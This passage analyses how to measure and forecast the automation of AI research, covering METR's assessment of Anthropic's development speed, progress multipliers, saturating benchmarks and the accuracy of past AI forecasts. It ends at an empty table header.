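The simplest definition is based on the share of research work that AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing this share, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. The share depends on what one counts. In the earlier ten-week project, coding makes up five of the nine weeks of human work, so AI that does all the coding has a 56% share. Its share of tasks could be 99% if the project involves hundreds of small scripts and only a few decisions about what to try. People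 would set the pace either way, because most of the project's time would still go to waiting for those decisions.

The progress multiplier, which compares the speed of research with what it would be without AI's help, can also mislead. Suppose AI makes every researcher ten times as productive at everything. Progress may be several times as fast, but a laboratory that lost half its researchers would still lose half its research labour, so progress would depend on people as much as before. Conversely, if AI replaced the whole staff and worked at their old speed, the multiplier would be 1 even though people no longer set the pace.

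The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines its Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone by a company's choice rather than by counting tasks. A company reaches it when it would rather keep only its AI researchers than only its best human ones. An outline of the group's argument at Interconnects distinguishes this from an earlier milestone, the "superhuman coder", which automates research engineering but not the rest of the job. A company could pass the SAR milestone while people still limited its speed. Suppose it would keep 60% of its progress with AI alone and 40% with people alone. It would choose the AI if it had to, but it can keep both, and hiring more people might still help a lot.

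Self-sustaining acceleration can happen without full automation, and it doesn't necessarily follow from it. Under the growth models, progress could still slow down when AI did all the research. The loop could also pass the threshold of about 15% more research effort per index point while people still did part of the work. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds plausible ways around two obstacles to such acceleration, scarce computing power for experiments and long training runs. Rising capability doesn't show that acceleration is self-sustaining, as Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Improves, Who Drives It*. They distinguish an AI system from its "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes to it. A fixed improver can keep producing better systems without getting better at improving them.

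Choosing research goals may take a director only one afternoon a month, so it hardly limits the pace of progress, though some people would say that humans are still in charge as long as they choose the goals. At the other extreme, Clark (2026) forecasts "no-human-involved AI R&D" in *Automating AI Research*. Axios reported this forecast as an AI fully training its successor, but Clark describes a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". The difference matters for scoring the forecast because a system could have that ability for years before any company let it do the job.

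A more direct test of whether people set the pace is to change how much they can do and measure how much progress changes. If people worked at half speed, the ten-week project would take 19 weeks, and the rate of progress would fall by 47%. With AI doing the coding, the same slowdown would stretch the project from 5.5 weeks to 9.5, a fall of 42%. So although AI coding makes the project about 1.8 times as fast when people work at full speed, progress still depends on people almost as much as before. If AI also did the deciding and checking, slowing people down would make no difference.

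### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Nobody has published a test like that. The best evidence so far is about speed and comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, released on 5 November 2026. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it gave METR's team "employee-like access" so that outsiders could understand its systems nearly as well as it does. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for data analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have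 unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz reports that including the newest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and thinks that someone looking only at public models could argue that scores jumped once, with no lasting change in speed.

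When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make some of the apparent speed-up an error in the old data, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The difference matters a lot to a forecaster, because 1.4 for the whole field is a much smaller change than 1.9 at one company.

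METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but it was very unsure of this too. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. According to Lorica, METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

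Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose when its findings depended on removed material, and says it could share its highest-level conclusions freely. But it says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it. So even the full version might not settle the matter.

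The baseline is easy to lose in retelling. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. But a year before the report was November 2025, when the faster period had already begun. METR compared the faster period with the average over the nineteen months before it.

### Why the shares don't add up to 100%

METR's factor of two compares the new speed of progress with the old one, while the progress multiplier compares today's speed with what it would be today without AI. The guess that AI supplies 80% of the extra speed lets us convert the first into the second. If the old speed is 1 and the new speed is 2, AI supplies 0.8 of the increase, so progress without it would run at 1.2 and the multiplier would be 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7.

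At a multiplier of m, taking AI away loses (m − 1)/m of current progress. That is 41% at exactly 1.7 and half at 2, which would be the multiplier if AI explained the whole speed-up. Applying the 80% guess to METR's other figures gives:

| New speed compared with old | Speed without AI | Progress multiplier | Progress lost without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 | 18% |
| 1.4 | 1.08 | 1.3 | 23% |
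| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 40% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 53% |

These figures don't account for any help from AI before October 2025. If AI had already made research 10% faster in the baseline period, the multiplier in the third row would be about 1.8.

If Anthropic lost all its people, it might lose nearly all its progress, because nobody would choose most of the goals or decide which results to trust. Removing AI would lose 40%, so the two losses could add up to about 140%. The total exceeds 100% because much of the progress needs both people and AI, and each calculation counts that progress in full. The 40% figure therefore doesn't mean that people supply the other 60%. The ten-week project also needs both. Removing AI lengthens it from five and a half weeks to ten, a 45% loss of speed, and removing people prevents it from finishing.

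So "AI causes 80% of the acceleration" doesn't mean that AI does 80% of the research. No value of the multiplier shows that people no longer matter. Even at a multiplier of 10, where removing AI would cut progress by 90%, removing people might still stop nearly all of it.

### How much faster are the researchers?

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Capability depends on both better algorithms and more computing power for training. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. That range is consistent with algorithms having previously supplied between half and two-thirds of progress. Because it is unclear how much of the speed-up comes from AI, Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3.

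Finding better algorithms also takes experiments, which need chips that AI doesn't supply. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress rises with the square root of each, so making progress 2 to 3 times faster with the same experiments takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and Cotra's estimate is perhaps 10 times the labour.

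Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all agree with the analysis, starts from the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, eight times the code makes the researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. Kwa then applies researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rule that overall speed rises with labour to the power 0.55, which gives a speed-up of only 1.77 times. Under this rule, doubling the overall speed takes 3.5 times the labour, compared with about ten times under Cotra's reasoning. Because these estimates differ so much, a laboratory could measure its researchers' productivity perfectly and still not know its progress multiplier.

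It can't measure that productivity perfectly, either. In a 2025 trial by METR, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines of code when they could use AI. Kwa calculates that if the factor were 1.8 at Anthropic, the productivity gain would fall to around 2. People also write code they would not have bothered with before, such as code that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, and this code may add very little to research.

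Asking the researchers isn't a good way around this problem. In the same trial, which used older AI and people with less practice using it, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Anthropic's staff later reported a median fourfold gain, and Cotra mentions informal reports of about twelvefold.

It is also unclear what such a number means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* strictly interprets a fourfold gain to mean that the company would value having its AI as much as having staff who worked four times as fast, in meetings and in thought as well as at the keyboard. Redwood's author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that point. METR (2026), reviewing the company's February risk report, judged that a staff survey cited there provided little evidence about overall risk, partly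 because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

Randomised trials, in which chance decides who may use AI for which task, should be more reliable than surveys, but the choice of people and tasks can still bias them. In a follow-up to its 2025 trial, METR (2026) found that developers were holding back the tasks where they expected AI to help most, so its estimate of how much AI helped was probably a lower bound. The follow-up also seemed to miss the most active AI users. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may have put some people off, though METR mostly blamed developers' higher expectations of AI. As AI becomes more useful, measuring its effect matters more, but fewer people will agree to work without it, so these trials become less reliable.

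### Measures that run out

Tests of AI models avoid the problem of asking people, but they can't measure improvement beyond a perfect score. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. At that rate it would reach 100% in about three months. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had not yet doubled the company's research speed, but lowered its confidence in that judgement because its most concrete task tests were "saturating".

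METR's time-horizon measure faces a similar limit. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* counts 170 tasks in the suite it examined. Of these, 66 take people no more than 30 seconds, and only seven are AI research tasks of at least eight hours. With so few long tasks, one or two lucky successes can considerably shift the estimate for the best models.

A test with no maximum score can still measure only a narrow skill. Anthropic repeatedly asks new models to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, made it about 52 times as fast the following April. A computer can check that result at once, which it can't do for the choice of a research direction. Even in programming, automatic checks miss a lot. According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would reject roughly half of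 the AI-written changes that pass a standard benchmark's tests.

METR's factor of two applies to well-specified tasks, but people set the pace mostly through less well-specified ones, such as choosing research problems. Models could therefore get better twice as fast at everything a benchmark can score while their progress in choosing research problems hardly sped up. People would then still set the pace, even though METR's figure was correct.

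One alternative to benchmarks is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training (lower is better). In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of this loss. He suggested that companies could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

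The main one is that loss doesn't register reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code by trial and error. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the paper, gives the examples:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
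| OpenAI o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Someone watching only the loss would have seen no progress across the three Claude models and would have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3. Companies can also shift the loss by changing the training mix or the test format. A limit on loss might push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Because each company measures loss with its own code, outsiders can compare only the slopes of the curves. Kaplan proposes combining several measures, including how much AI speeds up AI research, but that measure is subject to the attribution problem.

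### Looking for the effect outside the laboratories

If AI is speeding up research, discoveries should arrive faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collected public records up to August 2026 and looked for a change in slope around the start of the year. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and the human authors warn that mistakes probably remain.

The sharpest rise was in disclosed software vulnerabilities. The makers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. The count for cURL, a tool for transferring data, rose from 9 in 2025 to 36 by late June 2026. In the records that rate severity, reports of the more serious vulnerabilities accelerated too, but generally by less. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited grew much more slowly, though exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure.

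Mathematics had probably accelerated too. New papers in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July, but a paper isn't a discovery, so METR also checked well-known lists of open problems. AI had helped to solve three problems from those lists in 2026, which METR considered weak evidence of acceleration. (Mathematics has moved quickly since, so this count is out of date.)

The third group is closest to AI research. METR examined seven records of improving algorithms, including competitions to train small AI models as fast as possible and the strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware. None showed a clear change in slope like those in the records for vulnerabilities or mathematics. Stockfish had gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013 and was still improving at that rate.

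This seems to conflict with a doubling at Anthropic, but both findings could be right. Companies may keep their best algorithms secret, and METR notes that at least some of them limit how much their public models can help with building frontier AI. They may also spend far more on AI for their own research than anyone spends on a chess program. Or AI may be worse at this kind of discovery, in which case the benchmark gains at Anthropic are weaker evidence about future research speed than they appear. Public data can't distinguish between these explanations, and if companies are keeping their best algorithms secret, outsiders probably wouldn't notice when people stopped setting the pace.

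### A draft rule, and what people would still argue about

A bet needs a rule that two people who disagree about AI would both accept beforehand. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) tried to provide one by asking whether, in some two-year period before 2029, "effective compute" would grow by a larger factor than it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute measures the gap between two models by how much more computing power the older algorithms would have needed to match the newer model. A "yes" would mean progress ran more than three times as fast as it did from 2018 to 2024.

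That is specific, but it leaves out the cause. Companies could reach the target by buying chips much faster, even if people mattered as much as ever. The measure could also fail, because old algorithms might never match a new model on some tasks, no matter how much computing power they used.

A rule for the end of human pace-setting could use the half-speed test instead:

- **Event:** halving human research work at a leading AI company would slow its AI progress by less than 10%.
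- **Company:** any developer whose models have held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index in the previous twelve months.
- **Human research work:** all the hours people spend choosing, designing, coding, checking or approving research.
- **Evidence:** for six months, the company halves those hours on a random selection of projects, and outside evaluators with access like METR's compare the results with the remaining projects.
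- **Measures of progress:** the evaluators name them before the trial, and at least one must cover work that no computer can score automatically.
- **Deadline:** the end of 2030. If no company has allowed a trial by then, the bet is void.

The 10% threshold is a choice, but the more obvious threshold of half has a problem. In Cotra's simple model, labour and computing power matter equally, so people account for exactly half of the pace even without AI. If setting the pace required more than half, people would already fall short before AI had done anything. Halving the labour in that model slows progress by 29% without AI. A slowdown of less than 10% is well below that, and well below what the ten-week project gives for research without AI.

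The threshold also needs to be far from current estimates. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. With uncertainty that large, nobody could have settled a bet on whether the speedup had reached 2.

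Even a well-run trial would leave several disputes unsettled. Six months may be too short, because a laboratory can benefit for a while from good decisions that people made earlier. If people stopped making them, the damage might appear only a year later. Projects also share discoveries, so the ones with less human attention could borrow ideas from the others and seem to do better than they would alone. Halving the researchers' hours could also remove mostly wasted time, if they kept making the important decisions and dropped the meetings.

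A law requiring a person to approve every training run could keep the event from happening even if AI did everything else, because having fewer approvers would slow progress. That fits the definition, since people would be setting the pace, but someone who had bet on AI's abilities would feel cheated. If Anthropic met the condition while the rest of the field didn't, the rule would count it as a "yes", although a forecaster interested in AI as a whole might reasonably want to wait.

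The rule could also give a different result from Clark's. Suppose that in 2028 a company shows that one of its systems could build a successor alone, but it keeps people in charge of its main research because it trusts their judgement more. Clark's forecast would come true even though people still set the pace.

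## How well have forecasters predicted AI progress?

Nobody can yet score a forecast about when people will stop setting the pace of progress. But forecasters have answered many narrower questions about AI, and enough of the outcomes are now known to show how their forecasts tend to go wrong.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 participants forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in those fields, and others were superforecasters, people who had been highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known answers.

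Four of these were about how well AI would do on particular tests. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The fourth test was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

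| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no event, the average Brier score is 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25. A calibrated forecaster would occasionally see an event with a 2% chance happen, but would very rarely see four results like these in a row unless the results had a common cause.

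The experts did better on all four. But they also expected more than superforecasters did from green technology, and their forecasts there were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. So the experts may have been more accurate on AI partly because specialists expect a lot from the technology they study. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

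Individual members of both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the rule that extends the trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly, whereas AI test scores change quickly.

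### A survey of people who expected fast progress

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the next year of AI. The 421 who answered were mostly young in the field and expected a great deal from it. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025:

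| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

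This is a much better record than the tournament's, though it covers one year instead of two or three, and it includes an overestimate. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, while the best actual score was 74.5%.

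The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect, but partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that raised the top score from 2% to 24% by the company's own measurement. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) points out that o3 had already passed the earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of the following year. People who answered after the announcement guessed somewhat too high. The combined median was close to the actual score because it fell between the low forecasts and the high ones.

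Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory were worse. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion based on an August number for OpenAI. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple, when it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

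But they overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. One participant, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cyberattacks, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before anyone could score it.)

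Some respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges did, which looks like good calibration. For revenue, only 58% did. But everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same outcome. If one more product had sold well or badly, most of them would have been right or wrong together, so a hundred people's ranges for one number are much weaker evidence about calibration than one person's ranges for a hundred numbers.

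### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes it as 339 carefully chosen experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The experts' forecasts were too low, but the size of their error is very uncertain. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The previous leaders had solved one each, and three different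 problems between them. A model able to solve a fifth of such problems would get five or more out of 15 about one time in six.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast a stricter version of METR's time horizon, the length of task AI completes in 80% of its attempts rather than half. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

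Here too, some of the surprise comes from an old starting figure. Anthropic had been testing that model in April, so the panel was forecasting from a record that the best AI had probably already broken. A two-month-old figure does little harm when progress is slow, but it can make a forecast inaccurate when a time horizon can double between one measurement and the next.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) collects more results. In August 2025 Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. More than half a year before Todd and the panel answered, the AI Digest respondents had forecast 40% for the end of 2025. They did far better with older information, so who was asked mattered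 more than how recent their information was.

Other forecasts that Todd scored were also too low. Most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they had reached $100 billion by July. The worst miss came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would first solve a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of such a breakthrough by the end of 2027 at 7%, and now calls that estimate "woefully off".

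Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic about the pace of progress, and that what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on national output or employment by now.

### Where forecasters expected too much of AI

The clearest overestimate concerns a biology laboratory experiment. In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to groups that could use AI models or only the internet. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results before they came out.

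The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three tasks. The actual rates were 6.6% (about five people) and 5.2% (about four). The counts are too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI, but at a 27% success rate, about 20 people in the AI group would have completed all three. Superforecasters came closest, predicting 16% for the AI group, while virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off at 40%.

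The AI Digest respondents had underestimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological and other weapons. The two results can both be true, because a company can decide from tests and expert judgement that its model meets the definition of a higher risk level even if very few beginners with the same kind of model can complete all three laboratory tasks in eight weeks. AI has repeatedly exceeded forecasts of how well it would answer questions that a computer can mark. Forecasts of what people would achieve with AI have a mixed record, since revenue was far higher than expected and success in laboratory work was far lower.

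### Twenty-five years of borders and bombs

All these forecasts looked only a few years ahead, apart from the researchers' date for a mathematical breakthrough. Evidence about longer horizons has to come from other subjects, and there is very little of it. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that old forecasts are often too vague to score. Some are precise, such as one from 1980 that put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion. That was within about 3% of the true figure and closer than von Foerster's hyperbola.

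The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked forecasters in 1988 and 1997 which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons over the next five, ten and 25 years, and in 1997 also which borders would change. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. Accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster.

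Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the study, including small samples and little time for forecasters to think. They also gave forecasters a reasonable chance by choosing only variables that changed in fewer than a quarter of cases over 25 years. AI changes much faster. The top score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 94% in under two years, so a two-year forecast of AI may have to cover more change than a 25-year forecast of national borders. If accuracy depends on the amount of change rather than the number of years, faster AI progress shortens the period that people can forecast, even if they are no worse at forecasting.

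The study also tested whether people add up risk correctly. If an event has the same chance f of happening each year, and the years are independent, its chance of happening at least once in T years is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a century. People asked for the chance over a century often give an answer closer to 1%, because they reuse their yearly estimate without adjusting it for the longer period.

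Acceleration makes this mistake more serious. Suppose there is a 5% chance that people stop setting the pace of AI research next year. If the yearly chance stays at 5%, the chance that it happens within four years is 19%. If the yearly chance doubles each year, to 10%, 20% and then 40%, the four-year chance is 59%. Two forecasters who disagreed about which pattern to expect would still give the same forecast for next year, so next year's outcome wouldn't show which of them was right.

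### Can forecasters correct for it?

The simplest lesson from this record is to expect more progress. Todd did this with some success after finding two causes of the early errors. One was uncertainty about whether the faster trend of 2024 would last, which led to forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The other was a misunderstanding of how benchmark scores rise. At the low end, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so small early gains suggest that larger ones will follow. Todd says forecasts made after the end of 2025 were more accurate, although few of them have come due.

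Correcting a forecast to match the latest pace of progress works only if that pace holds steady. Suppose a forecaster expects some ability to double in 12 months and it doubles in six. If progress has moved to a faster steady trend, a new estimate of six months will stay right. But if each doubling takes half as long as the last, the next one will take three months, and the corrected forecast will again be too slow by a factor of two.

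Forecast errors should shrink once people notice a single change of trend, but should keep recurring in the same direction if progress continues to accelerate. The Forecasting Research Institute published its finding about the 2022 underestimates in September 2025, and its panel was then too low on programming that winter and on time horizons the following spring. These repeated underestimates fit continuing acceleration, but they could also have occurred because panelists ignored the earlier finding or started from old figures. But the people who answered AI Digest after o3 came out corrected immediately and went slightly too far.

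Forecasts of existing benchmarks will soon look better simply because scores are approaching the maximum. If AI already scores 94% on a test, forecasters can underestimate further gains by at most six percentage points.

The case for correcting forecasts is therefore reasonable for the next year of benchmark scores and weak for much else. A forecaster who raised every estimate by the same amount would have done better on revenue but worse on the virus experiment and public concern. The corrections also come from a period when people still chose most of the research goals, so we can't use them to estimate how large the errors would be once people no longer set the pace.

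### A dozen questions are fewer than they look

If errors were equally likely to be high or low, forecasts on four independent questions would all be too low one time in 16, which is suggestive. Forecasts on 12 would all be too low about one time in 4,000, which would settle the matter. But the questions here are not independent. Reasoning models helped with mathematics, programming and computer use at the same time, so a forecaster who failed to foresee those models would have been too low on all three.

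Statisticians have a formula for this. If n errors each have a correlation ρ with one another, they reveal as much about the average error as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 12 questions and a correlation of 0.5, which is only an illustration, that comes to 1.8. Adding more questions of the same kind could never raise it above two. Adding forecasters doesn't help either, since 421 people who answer one question still produce only one outcome.

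The record suggests only that most forecasters did not foresee one large improvement in AI between 2022 and 2026 and were slow to believe in it afterwards. It can't show that another such improvement will come, or that forecasters would miss it.

The forecasting record also doesn't show whose long-term views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about the risks of this century. Among the AI Digest respondents, those who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. People who agree about next year's scores can still disagree about what those scores mean. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that machines surpassing human workers are decades away, disagree largely about how much benchmarks reveal about progress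 towards such machines, and no benchmark result can settle that.

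## How are forecasts of AI-driven acceleration made now?

A forecaster has to fill in the steps between benchmark scores and a date for the automation of AI research. The most detailed public attempt is the AI Futures Model, a simulation that Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project released in December 2025. It turns assumptions about coding, research judgement and computing power into a range of dates. Anyone who doubts an assumption can change it and see how much the dates change.

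### From code to research judgement

The simulation starts with the resources a leading AI company will have over time, mainly researchers and computing power for training and experiments. It measures capability by effective compute. If a company doubles both its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms, effective compute rises fourfold.

As effective compute rises, AI takes over more of the coding. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, which arrives when the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The modelers have to decide how much effective compute that takes. They originally chose a task length at which coding would count as automated, then used METR's time horizons to estimate when AI would reach it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge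 weaknesses". Nobody knows which task length is right, or whether any finite length would do. People also disagree strongly about whether time horizons will keep doubling faster, which can change the date a lot.

In August 2026 they therefore added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, which they prefer. Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at those companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extend the trend in uplift minus one. If uplift is 1.5 today and the amount above 1 doubles every six months, uplift will be 2 in six months, 3 in a year and 5 in 18 months. They count coding as automated when the curve reaches the uplift they would expect from an Automated Coder. Uplift is closer than a test score to what they want to forecast, but much of the evidence for it comes from engineers' estimates of their own productivity,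 which have been badly wrong before.

Even when AI automates coding, research still requires deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The simulation includes the assumption that AI gets better at this skill, called research taste, as effective compute rises. Research effort is the volume of experiments multiplied by the quality of the taste that guides them. If AI coding lets a company run 30% more experiments on the same chips, and better choices make each one 20% more useful, research effort rises by 56%. More effort improves the algorithms faster, subject to diminishing returns. Better algorithms raise effective compute, which further improves AI's coding and taste.

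Almost every number in this loop is uncertain, so the authors give each one a range, draw values at random and run the simulation many times. If the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives before 2029 in half of the runs, the forecast is a 50% chance that it arrives by then. The spread of dates therefore depends on how wide the ranges are, and it doesn't reflect any mechanism missing from the equations.

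The forecasters' own estimates can differ from their model's output. In December 2025, the model's middle run with Lifland's settings took five years to get from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, but Lifland's own median estimate was two years.

### How the dates moved

The group first became widely known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published in April 2025. In it, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. The team considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later. Many readers nevertheless took the scenario as a prediction that this would happen in 2027. If a forecaster gives 25% to 2027, 20% to 2028, 15% to 2029 and 40% to later or never, the most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%. *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a member of the team, suggests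 reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast one, which leaves about a one-in-five chance that events move at least that quickly.

| When they made the forecast | Milestone | Date |
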